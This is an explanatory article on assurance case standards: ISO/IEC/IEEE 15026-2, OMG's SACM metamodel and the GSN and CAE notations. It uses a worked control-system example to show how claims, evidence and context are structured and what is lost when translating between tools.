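# Assurance case standards: ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the OMG's SACM and related metamodels

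## What an assurance case is and what ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 says it contains

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety, security or reliability. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Its readers have to decide whether to rely on the system, and they are often people who did not build it, such as regulators, certifiers, buyers and auditors.

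The older way to give assurance, still common, is to follow a guideline that lists the evidence to produce. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, cites DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. DO-178C lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but includes no explicit explanation of why meeting them is enough. When a system resembles earlier ones, their safety record largely makes up for the missing explanation. The developer of a new kind of system has no such record and has to explain why the evidence is enough, which is the purpose of an assurance case.

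A *claim* is a statement about the system that is true or false, such as "the probability of this hazard is below one in a million per year". An *evidence item* is a document, record or other artefact that the developer offers to support a claim. For this claim, it might be the report of a fault tree analysis, which calculates the probability of an unwanted event from the failures that could combine to cause it. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In all but small cases, the argument has several layers: the top claim rests on narrower claims, which may rest on still narrower ones, and only the lowest claims rest directly on evidence. Readers also need *context*, the definitions, assumptions and background documents that fix the meaning of a claim such as "the system is acceptably safe".

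### Notation, metamodel and content standard

Many developers draw their cases as diagrams, and two notations are widely used. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, shows claims as goals, reasoning steps as strategies and references to evidence as solutions, with further nodes for context, assumptions and justifications. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club's Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG), is the current definition of GSN and combines the notation's rules with guidance on using it well. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the consultancy Adelard, has fewer kinds of node, chiefly the three in its name. Rushby finds the diagrams much alike apart from the shapes and the direction of the arrows. He sees a larger difference in emphasis, with CAE users tending to write out at length why a step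 holds and GSN users relying more on the diagram's structure to convey the argument.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is a content standard, meaning it specifies what parts an assurance case has, whatever form the case takes. The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), requires no diagram, so a case in numbered paragraphs would do. A notation, such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defines how to draw a case. A metamodel defines the kinds of element a model may contain and the links allowed between them, and tool builders need one before their programs can store a case and pass it on. The one for assurance cases is the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the industry consortium Object Management Group. For example, a case might reason from "every hazard is under control" to "the system is safe". The content standard has a term for this step and a rule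 about what it connects, GSN has a symbol for it, and SACM has element types that a program can create and save.

There was a practical reason to define the content separately. Rushby complained that parts of the meaning of GSN and CAE diagrams were undefined or depended on the tool, and that GSN's users were still debating what its context nodes meant. The stated purpose of 15026-2 is to give a description precise enough to prevent inconsistent and subjective use of the terms.

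### The series and its editions

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 is the second of the standard's four parts. Part 1, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), explains the concepts and terms the other parts use; its second edition came out in December 2025. Part 3, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), is in its third edition and specifies integrity levels, which are degrees of confidence that a system meets a requirement for reducing risk. Part 4, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2021), gives guidance on how to achieve a claim, and show that it has been achieved, over a system's life cycle. The 2021 text is still in force but due for revision, and voting has closed on a draft second edition. Part 2 dates from November 2022. Japan has adopted it as JIS X 0134-2, and the Japanese Standards Association's *システム及びソフトウェア技術* (2024) is a translation with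 the same structure and technical content.

The first edition of Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), was a different sort of document, which set minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a case. It named five principal components: claims, arguments, evidence, justifications and assumptions. Each component had to be unambiguous, accessible and uniquely identified, and readers had to be able to trace its origin and history. Other clauses covered justifying the choice of top-level claim and the method of reasoning. Under the conformance clause, a case either met the requirements or did not, but authors could use whatever terms they liked.

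For the 2022 edition, the committee changed the stated subject to "structure terminology" and deleted the separate conformance clause. It also replaced the list of components with a set of nested types, most of them records with named fields. Justifications and assumptions are no longer separate components. A writer may put the justification for a reasoning step in a context. Basic assumptions, which are shared by assurance cases across a whole field, also go in a context, and an assumption behind a piece of evidence goes in the evidence item.

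Neither edition sets requirements for the quality of an assurance case's content. The 2022 definition of an assurance case calls for a "convincing and sound" argument, but the introduction states that there are no such requirements. A fault tree report that misses half the possible failures therefore fits the structure as well as a correct one.

### The record and its fields

In the 2022 edition an assurance case is a record, in the programmer's sense of a bundle of named fields, and it has three of them:

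- The main field holds one supported claim, which is the top-level claim together with its argument and its context.
- The evidence field holds a set of evidence items.
- The report field holds a narrative introduction, which describes the system to the reader and states the same top-level claim.

The argument in the main field refers to items in the evidence field rather than containing the evidence. One report can therefore support several claims, and the people who maintain the reports can manage them separately from the argument.

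An evidence item has four parts. The first is the artefact, such as a test report, a design description, a contract, a law or a scientific paper on established theory. The second is the scope within which the artefact applies. The third is its uncertainty, which covers both the credibility of the source and the accuracy of any measurement. The fourth is the set of assumptions that go with it, all of which must hold together. For a fault tree report, the scope might be one version of the hardware, the uncertainty might lie in the failure rates of the parts, and a typical assumption would be that the parts fail independently.

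Part 2 takes its definition of a claim from Part 1. A claim is a true-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about whether the value stays within those limits, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Part 2 cites the 2019 edition of Part 1 by date and clause number, and under its own rules a dated reference means that edition only. So Part 2 still formally relies on the 2019 edition for its definition, even though the 2025 edition has replaced it.

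A context is a list in which each entry defines a term or identifier, states a basic assumption, or refers to a document about the system. An inference is a step of reasoning that derives one claim, the conclusion, from a list of others, the premises. It may be a general rule of logic or specific to the case at hand. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 also allows an "obvious inference", a step that the writer expects readers to accept without further reasons, and writing it down at least shows readers that the step is there.

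### Why the definition is recursive

These pieces come together in two definitions, each of which uses the other. A vertical bar means "or", and any list of contexts may be empty:

```
supported claim = claim + argument + list of contexts

argument = undeveloped
         | list of contexts + reference to an evidence item
         | list of contexts + inference + list of supported claims
```

A supported claim contains an argument. If that argument is an inference, it contains further supported claims, each with its own argument. Because the definition is recursive, two short rules are enough for a case of any depth. Each branch ends at a reference to evidence or at an undeveloped argument, which is a placeholder that the writer means to replace later.

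The annexed examples, which JSA prints in full, build this up step by step. The smallest is one claim with one evidence item under it. Adding a new claim above it, with an inference from the old claim to the new one, produces another supported claim, so the step can be repeated. In a later example, the top claim rests on two lower claims, one with evidence and one with an undeveloped argument. The top claim is incomplete, however good the evidence for the first lower claim, because a supported claim counts as incomplete if it contains an undeveloped argument anywhere.

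Under the 2022 definition, every claim needs an argument, even if the argument is only a placeholder. A single step also cannot mix evidence with lower claims, which many people do when they sketch a case. In Rushby's introductory diagram, for example, the top claim rests in one step on a lower claim and an evidence item, and the lower claim rests on two more items. To fit the definition, a writer would add a claim stating what the first item shows, supported by that item, and infer the top claim from the two claims below it. The other two items also need a claim each, unless the writer combines them into one item. Keeping them separate adds three claims in total to a diagram that began with two. This takes more work, but it makes the writer state what each item is supposed to establish before using it.

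A context's scope depends on its position. A context in a supported claim applies to the claim and its whole argument. A context inside an argument applies to the inference and the claims under it, or to the reference to evidence, but not to the claim the argument supports.

### Control system X

Annex B contains a fuller example, adapted from the GSN community standard. It concerns a control system called X with three known hazards, H1, H2 and H3. The table gives the content of the example's main field as JSA set it out, with the claims paraphrased.

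| Claim | What it states | Its argument | Context of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | X is acceptably safe in operation | A1: inference R1 from C2 and C3 | X1: role and operating environment; X2: definition of X |
| C2 | All identified hazards are eliminated or sufficiently mitigated | A2: inference R2 from C4, C5 and C6 | X3: tolerability targets; X4: the hazards |
| C3 | The software was developed to a safety integrity level that suits the hazards | Undeveloped | X4 |
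| C4 | H1 is eliminated | A3: formal verification report | None |
| C5 | H2 occurs less than 1 in 1,000,000 times a year | A4: fault tree report | None |
| C6 | H3 occurs less than 1 in 1,000 times a year | A4: fault tree report | None |

The top-level inference, R1, rests on a claim about the product itself (C2) and a claim about the process used to develop its software (C3). R2 then supports C2 hazard by hazard. The tolerability targets in X3 are to eliminate H1 and to keep H2 at one in a million per year and H3 at one in a thousand. C4, C5 and C6 match these targets one for one, so anyone who accepts the three claims and the targets can check the step to C2 by comparing them.

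C4 rests on a formal verification report, which records a mathematical check of a design against its specification. C5 and C6 share one argument and one fault tree report, so if the fault tree is wrong, both claims lose their support. Because branches can meet in this way, Rushby warns that a structured argument need not be a tree.

The evidence field contains five documents, but only the formal verification and fault tree reports directly support a claim. The contexts refer to the other three, which are the definition of X, the description of its role and environment, and the functional hazard analysis report. "Evidence" therefore has a broader meaning in this field than in the argument.

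C3 has no argument yet. Because C1 contains C3, the case is incomplete and C1 is not yet established, although everything under C2 is in place. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 provides the undeveloped argument for this situation, so that a writer can finish one part first and mark what is missing.

One more context, X5, belongs to argument A2. It is the assumption that all hazards have been identified. C2 covers only *identified* hazards, so it would still be true if there were a fourth hazard that nobody had noticed, but that hazard could make C1, the claim that X is acceptably safe, false. The assumption is therefore needed in the step from C2 up to C1. X5 sits one level lower, inside A2, and under the rule on contexts it does not apply to that step. A reviewer might ask the developer to move it, or to turn it into a claim with the hazard analysis as evidence. The 2022 edition requires neither change,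 since the example already has the required structure.

ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 lists several sources of doubt in a case, namely the validity of the inferences, the scope and relevance of the context, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. In the example, the inferences are R1 and R2, the contexts are X1 to X5, and the evidence is the two reports at the bottom. The standard also expects developers to maintain a case as the system changes. If the owner moved X to a new site, the description of its environment would change. Because that context is attached to the top claim, developers would need to review every claim in the case.

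### What applying the standard involves

Under clause 4.2 of the 2022 edition, the developer supplies the assurance case, a logical mapping between the case and the structure above, and records documenting that the case meets the standard's requirements. The case has that structure and is either an artefact of the system or a collection of artefacts.

The mapping and the records go in the "content of the report" field of the narrative introduction. The introduction's other fields describe the system and its services, the environment of use, the life cycle (with emphasis on the moves into and out of service), and the top-level claim with a discussion of its uncertainty. Another field covers changes relevant to that claim, both those made since the previous version of the system and those planned for the next.

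The mapping lets a team keep its own notation and vocabulary. If the engineers behind X had written their case as a prose report, they would record, for example, that the opening statement is C1, that section 2 is the supported claim for C2, and that the list of attached documents is the evidence field. A team with a GSN diagram would start by mapping goals to claims. Annex C lists such correspondences for GSN, CAE and SACM.

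According to JSA, a developer may leave part of the structure without a counterpart in the case, but must then document a justification for the omission. The mapping can also supply information missing from the case. If a claim does not state its uncertainty, the developer may declare in the mapping that the uncertainty is negligible. If the specialists who wrote different parts of a case use the same word for different things, the mapping can include the information a reader needs to translate between them.

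## How SACM represents an assurance case

A person looking at a diagram of the assurance case for control system X can see that one box is a claim and another is a report, but software needs that information to be stored. If the engineers drew the case in a general drawing program, the saved file contains rectangles, lines and text, each with a position on the page. If someone then finds an error in the fault tree report, the safety team will want a list of every claim that depends on it. A program can search the file for "fault tree", but the file doesn't record whether the line beside those words means "is evidence for" or "is context for", or is only decoration.

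In a SACM model, every claim, report and link is a separate element with a type defined by SACM, and each link identifies the elements it connects. A program can therefore start at a report and follow the links up to the claims. The current formal version of SACM, from the Object Management Group (OMG), is 2.3. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), the text of version 2.0, notes that an argument in SACM may still be incomplete, invalid or wrong.

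### Packages

A SACM model groups its elements into packages, which work much like folders. The outermost is an AssuranceCasePackage, and this is normally what people send each other when they exchange a case. It can contain smaller assurance case packages, and OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Packages* lists three other kinds that it can contain:

- An ArgumentPackage holds the claims and the links between them.
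- An ArtifactPackage holds descriptions of the evidence.
- A TerminologyPackage holds the terms and phrases that the other packages use.

The fault tree report remains an ordinary document. The artifact package contains an Artifact element that describes it, with a version and a date. Other elements can record the Technique used (fault tree analysis), the Participant who carried it out, the Activity that produced the report, with its start and end times, the Resource where the file is, and an Event such as a review. A Property can record any other characteristic, such as the scope or uncertainty that ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 includes in an evidence item.

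Packages can be nested, but an argument package that contains other argument packages may contain nothing else. If the engineers put the hazard argument for X in its own package inside a larger one, they would also have to move the larger package's remaining claims into nested packages.

### Claims, references and links

Each kind of element in a metamodel is a *class*. An argument in SACM 2.3 consists mainly of six:

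- **Claim:** a single claim, such as C5.
- **ArgumentReasoning:** a piece of text that explains a step in the argument.
- **ArtifactReference:** a pointer from the argument to an artifact.
- **AssertedInference:** a link from one or more premises to a conclusion.
- **AssertedEvidence:** a link from one or more artifact references to a claim that the artifacts help to establish.
- **AssertedContext:** a link from an artifact reference or a claim to the element whose meaning or scope it fixes. A claim in this role is a precondition.

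Every link has at least one source and exactly one target, and may refer to one ArgumentReasoning element. Version 2.3 also has two classes of link between artifact references, AssertedArtifactSupport and AssertedArtifactContext. OMG's *SACM Argumentation Metamodel* warns that AssertedArtifactSupport can be ambiguous because a document usually contains many statements. It is clearer to write the statements out as claims and link those.

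The word "asserted" in these names means that the link is something the author puts forward. In SACM, claims and links are both *assertions*, and a link can have another link as its target, so the model can record an objection to a link. For example, a reviewer might accept everything in the fault tree report but deny that it supports the claim on H2.

### Declarations and counter-evidence

Each assertion has one of six declarations, which record its status:

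| Declaration | Meaning |
|---|---|
| asserted | The author puts the assertion forward. This is the default. |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence. |
| assumed | The author takes the assertion to be true without supporting it. |
| axiomatic | The author declares the assertion true as an axiom, so it needs no argument. |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has overturned the assertion. |
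| asCited | The assertion stands in for another one and takes its declaration from there. |

A claim with the value "asserted" may have no supporting argument yet. OMG explains that readers should expect one, though it may be unfinished. The value "needsSupport" explicitly marks a claim whose support is missing, so a program can list these claims.

Links also have a true-or-false attribute called isCounter, which when true makes a link count against its target instead of supporting it. If the operator's log showed that hazard H2 had occurred twice last year, a reviewer could add the log as an artifact and link it to the claim on H2 with an AssertedEvidence whose isCounter is true. Because the link is separate from the claim's declaration, the developers can record the reviewer's counter-evidence while they investigate, and change the claim to "defeated" only if they accept it.

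### Part of control system X as a model

The listing encodes C2 (the claim that all identified hazards are under control), C5 (the claim about H2), the fault tree report and the undeveloped C3. It omits C1, C4 and C6, which are claims of the same kind as C5.

```
Argument package
  Claim              C2   declaration: asserted
  Claim              C5   declaration: asserted
  Claim              C3   declaration: needsSupport
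  ArgumentReasoning  N2   "Each hazard meets its target"
  AssertedInference  R2   sources: C4, C5, C6   target: C2   reasoning: N2
  AssertedInference  R1   sources: C2, C3       target: C1
  ArtifactReference  F    refers to: FT
  AssertedEvidence   E5   source: F   target: C5
  AssertedEvidence   E6   source: F   target: C6

Artifact package
  Artifact           FT   fault tree report, with version and date
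```

To find what depends on the report, a program starts at FT and finds the reference F. It follows the links E5 and E6 from F to C5 and C6, then R2 to C2, and finally R1 to C1.

Claim C3 has no evidence or inference supporting it. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, an undeveloped argument stands in for the missing support. SACM doesn't need a placeholder element, because declaring the claim "needsSupport" records the same thing.

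In the 15026-2 version, C5 and C6 share one argument, A4. SACM needs two evidence links, E5 and E6, because a link has only one target. A reviewer can therefore treat the two claims differently. Rough data on component failures might be good enough for C6 but not for C5, which sets a much stricter limit. The reviewer would then challenge E5 but not E6.

SACM also lets a modeller attach X5, the misplaced assumption that all hazards have been identified, to the reasoning step it belongs to. X5 can be a claim with the declaration "assumed". Since R1 is an assertion, an AssertedContext can run from X5 to R1 itself and mark X5 as a precondition of that step.

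### Citation, patterns and terms

Any SACM element can be a *citation* that stands in for another element and points to it. This lets two packages use the same claim without duplicating it. When a citation of a claim has the declaration "asCited", its status follows that of the original. If the original becomes "defeated", so does the citation.

An element can also be *abstract*, which makes it part of a pattern or template. A developer of many control systems might write an abstract claim, "hazard H occurs less than N times a year". C5 and C6 would then be concrete claims, each with an abstractForm link to the abstract one. OMG specifies that the linked elements should have the same type, and that the concrete element should satisfy any constraints on the abstract one.

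Artifacts can be abstract too, which helps when people agree on evidence before it exists. In an example from OMG, a supplier and a certifier agree that the supplier will keep a hazard log, a record of a system's known hazards. The model first contains the log as an abstract artifact, and the supplier changes the attribute isAbstract to false once the log exists. One abstract artifact can also be the basis for several systems' logs if the logs share a structure.

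The terminology package lets developers define the terms they use in claims. To a program, "H2" in the text of C5 is only two characters. A developer can instead create a Term for H2 and set its externalReference attribute to the address of something outside the model, such as H2's entry in the hazard log. An Expression combines terms into a phrase, and C5 can refer to the expression in place of plain text. Every claim about H2 then uses the same term, which a reader can follow to the definition. However, someone could change the log entry to describe a different hazard without changing the model. Developers can also skip defining terms and write claims as ordinary sentences.

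### Joining the cases of separate components

Suppose another company supplies the software for X and has its own assurance case. It may be willing to show its customer the main claims but not the whole argument. In SACM, the supplier can add an *interface* to its package. An interface contains only citations to the elements the supplier wants others to use. OMG compares it to a public header file, which lists the parts of a component that other programs may call. A package can have several interfaces, for example one for customers and another for a regulator.

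A *binding* is a package that joins two or more others. The engineers behind X could create one that cites their claim C3 and the supplier's claim about how it developed the software, with an inference from the supplier's claim to C3. The binding can also contain reasoning that explains why the supplier's claim is enough. Artifacts and terminology have bindings too, so the engineers could record that one company's report derives from the other's, or relate the terms the two companies use.

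The SACM 2.3 text is inconsistent about what an argument binding can contain. OMG describes a binding as containing an argument that connects the cited claims, but a formal rule requires every element in the binding to be a citation. Read literally, the rule excludes the new inference that connects the claims.

### From two metamodels to version 2.3

SACM began as two metamodels, the Structured Assurance Evidence Metamodel and the Argumentation Metamodel, which OMG's members completed around the middle of 2010. Version 1.0 put both in a common container with little change to either. OMG produced it in spring 2012 and adopted it in January 2013, according to the standard's official web page, *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026).

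A task force then set out to merge the two parts properly. According to OMG, it aimed to support ISO/IEC 15026-2 and GSN better, make terms consistent, and make the design simpler and more modular. It also wanted patterns and templates, partly to help people with little experience of assurance cases, such as auditors and acquisition officials. The task force had a draft by the summer of 2013, but the changes were too large for a minor release, so version 1.1 only tidied up terms and fixed logical problems. The official page dates version 1.1 to June 2015, while the 2.0 text dates it to July.

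The redesign came out as version 2.0 in March 2018 and replaced version 1.1. It uses ideas about artifacts and processes from OPENCOSS, a European project on certifying safety-critical systems, and ideas about patterns from another OMG standard.

Version 2.0 had no diagram notation of its own. Version 2.1 (April 2020) added one, which Selviandro developed in a University of York doctoral thesis, *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation* (2021). A claim is a rectangle, and a link is a dot with plain lines to its sources and an arrow to its target. Context links end in a small square instead of an arrowhead.

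Even in this notation, a diagram can correspond to more than one model, so two tools could save the same diagram differently. Wheeler's February 2026 problem report, *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, describes a line joining an ArgumentReasoning box to the dot of an inference. In the example, this would be a line from N2 to R2. The line might make N2 a source of the inference, like C4, C5 and C6, but the specification describes sources as assertions, and ArgumentReasoning is not an assertion. It might instead stand for the separate reasoning link, which has no symbol in the notation. Wheeler recommends allowing ArgumentReasoning as a source but accepts the other reading as plausible.

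OMG adopted SACM 2.2 in June 2021 and SACM 2.3 in October 2023. The main addition in 2.3 was a profile for the Unified Modeling Language (UML), which many software engineers use for design diagrams. The profile lets UML tools work with SACM elements. Version 2.3, the formal version of SACM, still cites the 2011 edition of 15026-2 as a dated reference, so it relies on that edition rather than the current one from 2022.

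### What version 2.4 changes

OMG published SACM 2.4 as a beta in September 2026, for information only. Developers who want to comply should still follow 2.3. A draft annex, OMG's *Transformation from SACM 2.3 to SACM 2.4*, lists the differences, though details may have changed before the beta.

The draft replaces the separate binding packages for arguments, artifacts and terminology with a single BindingPackage, and tightens the rules on which packages may contain which others. In 2.3, a side effect of the design is that every element of an argument technically counts as an artifact. Robert Martin of the research organisation MITRE objects in OMG's *SACM 2.4 RTF*, the task force's list of issues, that this made it possible to connect anything to anything. To correct this, the draft gives the argument and artifact classes a neutral common base.

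In SACM 2.3, a citation refers directly to another SACM element. The 2.4 draft of OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Base Classes* adds an attribute for an IRI, an internationalised form of web address, which can identify an element in another model. X's engineers could then cite a claim in the supplier's model without importing that model. An artifact can likewise have the address of an outside document and a reference to part of it, such as the pages on H2 in the fault tree report.

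The two classes of link between artifacts disappear, leaving AssertedInference, AssertedEvidence and AssertedContext. Evidence and context links may now run from one artifact reference to another, so the separate classes are redundant.

The list of declarations shrinks from six to three: asserted, assumed and axiomatic. The task force removed "defeated" and "asCited" because it considers them "orthogonal ideas", meaning that they describe something different from the rest of the list. An element now counts as a citation if it points to another element. A flag called needsDevelopment replaces "needsSupport" and can go on any element, including a term or an artifact. Another flag, isDefeated, can go on any part of an argument, including a whole package, and may be left blank if nobody has decided.

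C3, the claim about how the developers built the software, shows what the separate flags add:

| Situation of C3 | Version 2.3 | Draft of version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written its argument yet | needsSupport | asserted, needsDevelopment |
| The team assumes it for now and will argue for it later | assumed *or* needsSupport | assumed, needsDevelopment |
| Nobody has written its argument, and the team accepts that an audit has overturned it | needsSupport *or* defeated | asserted, needsDevelopment, isDefeated |

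In the last two situations, an author using 2.3 has to leave something out. If the team changes C3 from "needsSupport" to "defeated" after the audit, a program that lists claims without arguments will no longer include C3, although its argument is still missing.

Separate flags have a drawback that came up during the drafting of version 1.0. The drafts gave claims two independent attributes, "assumed" and "toBeSupported". In *ARM*, a comment on behalf of Adelard, Emmet objected that no claim should be both. Allowing only one value per claim rules out that combination, but the 2.4 draft permits it again. The combination makes sense while a project is in progress, as the second row of the table shows. In a finished case, a claim marked as both assumed and in need of development could be a deliberate assumption with a flag that someone forgot to clear, or a gap that nobody filled, and a reviewer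 would have to ask the author which.

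## Translating between GSN, CAE and SACM, and between tools

Suppose engineers draw their assurance case in GSN, and a customer wants to review it in a tool made for CAE. The tool has to open the file, convert each GSN element into a suitable CAE element, and display a diagram that makes the same argument as the original. People call each of these "interoperability", but a tool can succeed at one and fail at the next. For example, it might open the file without an error but show an assumption as an incidental comment.

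### The correspondences in Annex C

Annex C of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2:2022 compares the standard's terms with those of GSN version 3, SACM version 2.2 and CAE. The table condenses that comparison, based on JSA's translation.

| 15026-2 | GSN | SACM | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim | Claim |
| Inference | Strategy | ArgumentReasoning | Argument |
| Context | Context | ArtifactReference | None |
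| Context | Assumption | Claim, "assumed" | None |
| Context | Justification | Claim, "axiomatic" | None |
| Evidence item | Evidence item | Artifact | Evidence |
| Reference to an evidence item | Solution | ArtifactReference | None |
| Supported claim | Argument | ArgumentPackage | None |
| Argument | None | None | None |
| Narrative introduction | None | None | None |

The comparison covers only GSN's core symbols. GSN's modules and parameters have no counterpart in 15026-2, so the standard's structure cannot fully express diagrams that use them. Some of the standard's terms also have no GSN equivalent. The Japanese translators found that the international text wrongly implied that all the terms map to GSN, and they inserted the words "some of".

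The word "argument" means something different in 15026-2, GSN and CAE. In 15026-2, an argument is everything that supports a claim, but not the claim itself. In GSN, it includes the claim at the top. In CAE, it is a single node that explains one step, which 15026-2 calls an inference.

Annex C is also inconsistent about evidence in CAE. Its table matches a CAE evidence node with the evidence item, but in the text below the table, the node is only a reference to the item. The text is more accurate, since a node in a diagram can point to a fault tree report but can't contain it.

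Unfinished claims are also difficult to translate. Under Annex C, a SACM claim should be declared "needsSupport" if its argument contains an undeveloped argument. In the example, C3 (the claim about how the developers built the software) has no argument yet, and the top claim, C1, depends on C3, so both would be "needsSupport". GSN marks only C3 as "undeveloped". If a program converted every "needsSupport" back to "undeveloped", it would also mark C1, even though C1 has an argument.

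### Two mappings into SACM

The text of SACM 2.3 contains no mapping, only the addresses of two web pages. In *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) published metamodels for GSN and CAE and programs that convert both to SACM 2.0. They define each GSN element as a kind of SACM element. For example, a goal is a kind of Claim, and a solution is a kind of ArtifactReference. The programs convert a diagram mostly by replacing each element with the SACM element it extends. They do not convert SACM back to GSN or CAE.

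Wei and colleagues had some trouble with GSN's context node because it can hold either a statement or a reference to a document. They made it a kind of ArgumentAsset, an abstract class that can't have direct instances, so anyone writing a converter still has to choose a more specific class.

The draft of SACM 2.4 replaces the two web addresses with full GSN and CAE profiles, set out in OMG's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases*. OMG recommends writing cases directly in SACM but lets people use GSN as a notation on top of it. The draft differs in several places from the 2019 mapping by Wei and colleagues. For example, it makes GSN solutions and CAE evidence nodes types of Artifact, while the 2019 mapping makes them types of ArtifactReference. A program written to read a pointer to the fault tree report would instead find an element describing the report itself.

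The notations also change. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2019 that GSN had no specific way to express counter-arguments. GSN version 3 added challenges in 2021, and the 2.4 draft maps them to SACM's isCounter attribute.

### Strategies, and what happens without them

A GSN strategy is a box with a goal above it and goals below, whereas SACM's ArgumentReasoning is attached to a link. Wei and colleagues' converter therefore finds the goals above and below the strategy and creates one inference from the lower goals to the upper one. In the example, the strategy "argue over each identified hazard" becomes an inference from C4, C5 and C6 to C2, the claim that all identified hazards are under control.

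The 2.4 draft keeps the strategy as a node, and every GSN link has exactly two ends. The same step then takes four inferences, one from each of the three lower claims to the strategy and one from the strategy to C2.

The difference matters if the engineers have decided to argue hazard by hazard but haven't yet written the lower goals. The 2019 converter creates an inference only when there are goals below the strategy, so it would keep the strategy's text but not connect it to C2. In the 2.4 draft, the strategy can keep its link to C2 and be flagged needsDevelopment.

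GSN authors may also leave out a strategy and connect C2 directly to C4, C5 and C6. According to JSA, this amounts to what 15026-2 calls an "obvious inference". It is a single step from three premises. But if a converter turns each GSN line into a SACM inference, it produces three separate steps, including one from "H1 is eliminated" to "all identified hazards are under control". That step is plainly bad, and the engineers never made it. The converter could merge the three lines into one inference, but authors may also use the same lines to give several independent reasons for a goal.

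One way to avoid the ambiguity is to require a strategy between linked goals. Denney and Pai's *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* describes AdvoCATE, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center. Its formal definition of an argument forbids direct links between goals, but such links are common in practice, so users can set the tool to give a warning instead of an error. The definition also forbids a node with two parents. A GSN diagram of X in which C5 and C6 share one solution node for the fault tree report would therefore get a warning.

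CAE raises the opposite problem. In the 2.4 draft, CAE evidence can support either a claim or an argument node. When it supports an argument node, the nearest GSN equivalent is a solution directly under a strategy, which the GSN standard forbids. To translate the diagram, someone has to write a new goal stating what the evidence shows, which a program can't do reliably.

### Context and assumptions

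CAE has no named element for context. According to JSA, an author can instead put the information in the claim, in a "side-warrant" (a statement of why a step holds), or in an "Other" node. OMG's 2.4 draft describes "Other" nodes as helping readers understand a case without being part of its logical argument, and maps them to elements such as comments and constraints.

That description doesn't suit X3, the context that defines the tolerability targets, because readers need those targets to check the step from C4, C5 and C6 to C2.

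Assumptions are harder still, because Annex C and the 2.4 draft give them different roles. Suppose the engineers have moved X5, the assumption that all hazards have been identified, up to C1, where the argument needs it. Under Annex C, X5 becomes a claim declared "assumed", and an AssertedContext link connects it to C1. The model then means that X is acceptably safe provided that all hazards have been identified. The premises are still C2 and C3.

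In the 2.4 draft, the link from an assumption is an AssertedInference, so X5 is also a premise. The model now means that X is acceptably safe, partly because all hazards have been identified. If a fourth hazard is found, the Annex C version leaves a conditional claim whose condition has failed, while the 2.4 version leaves an unconditional claim that has lost one of its premises.

The change also affects simple automatic checks. Suppose the engineers attach to C3 the assumption that the compiler works correctly. In the 2.4 draft, C3 then has an incoming inference, even though nobody has written an argument for it. A program that lists claims with no inference or evidence would miss C3 unless it ignored inferences from assumptions or also checked the needsDevelopment flag. The draft treats justifications the same way, so a note on why the team chose a method would also count as a premise.

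*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) takes a third approach, in a version of GSN designed for automated reasoning. It keeps assumptions as context but adds a rule that if an assumption is untrue, so is any element in its context. This rule is too strong for X. An overlooked hazard would remove a reason to believe that X is safe, but X might still be safe if the hazard were trivial.

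### Control system X there and back

The next table shows part of the case translated from GSN through SACM to CAE, using Annex C, and then back. The return translation of the "Other" nodes uses the 2.4 draft.

| Part of the case | GSN | SACM | CAE | Back in GSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2, C4, C5, C6 | Goals | Claims | Claims | Goals |
| R2, the step to C2 | Strategy | ArgumentReasoning and an inference | Argument | Strategy |
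| The two reports | Solutions | ArtifactReferences | Evidence | Solutions |
| X3 (targets), X4 (hazards) | Contexts | ArtifactReferences | "Other" nodes | Comments, with no GSN symbol |
| X5, on R2 | Assumption | Claim, "assumed" | "Other" node | Comment, with no GSN symbol |
| C3 | Undeveloped goal | Claim, "needsSupport" | Claim | Goal |

The claims, the reasoning step and the references to evidence all come back. The trip loses:

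- the difference between a context and an assumption;
- the formal role of X3, X4 and X5 in the argument;
- the mark showing that the engineers know C3 is unfinished.

The engineers could preserve the meaning of X3 and X4 by writing them into the claims before the translation. C2 would then name the hazard analysis report and state the target for each hazard. When translated back to GSN, it would be one long goal with no context nodes. X4 also belongs to C3, so both claims would refer to the hazard analysis, and someone would have to keep the two references consistent.

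The conversion would also remove any information the engineers had added in SACM that the diagrams cannot represent, such as the separate record of who carried out the fault tree analysis and when.

### Files and conformance

SACM tools exchange models in XMI, an XML file format for moving models between programs. OMG defines five conformance points in SACM 2.3, each of which requires a tool to import and export particular content as XMI:

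| Conformance point | What the tool exchanges |
|---|---|
| Assurance Case Model (mandatory) | A whole assurance case package |
| Argumentation Model | An argument package |
| Artifact Model | An artifact package |
| Terminology Model | A terminology package |
| SACM UML Profile | SACM models made in UML tools |

SACM's Argumentation Model compliance point is meant for existing GSN and CAE tools and doesn't require support for artifacts or terminology. But the mandatory compliance point covers the entire metamodel, so a GSN editor that handles only arguments could meet the Argumentation Model point and still not conform to SACM as a whole.

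Conformance determines whether a program can read the file, but not how a GSN strategy should look in SACM. The annex on notations is informative, so nobody has to follow it. The conformance points also don't require a tool to export everything it imported, so a program could read a reviewer's counter-evidence, have nowhere to keep it, and save a valid file without it.

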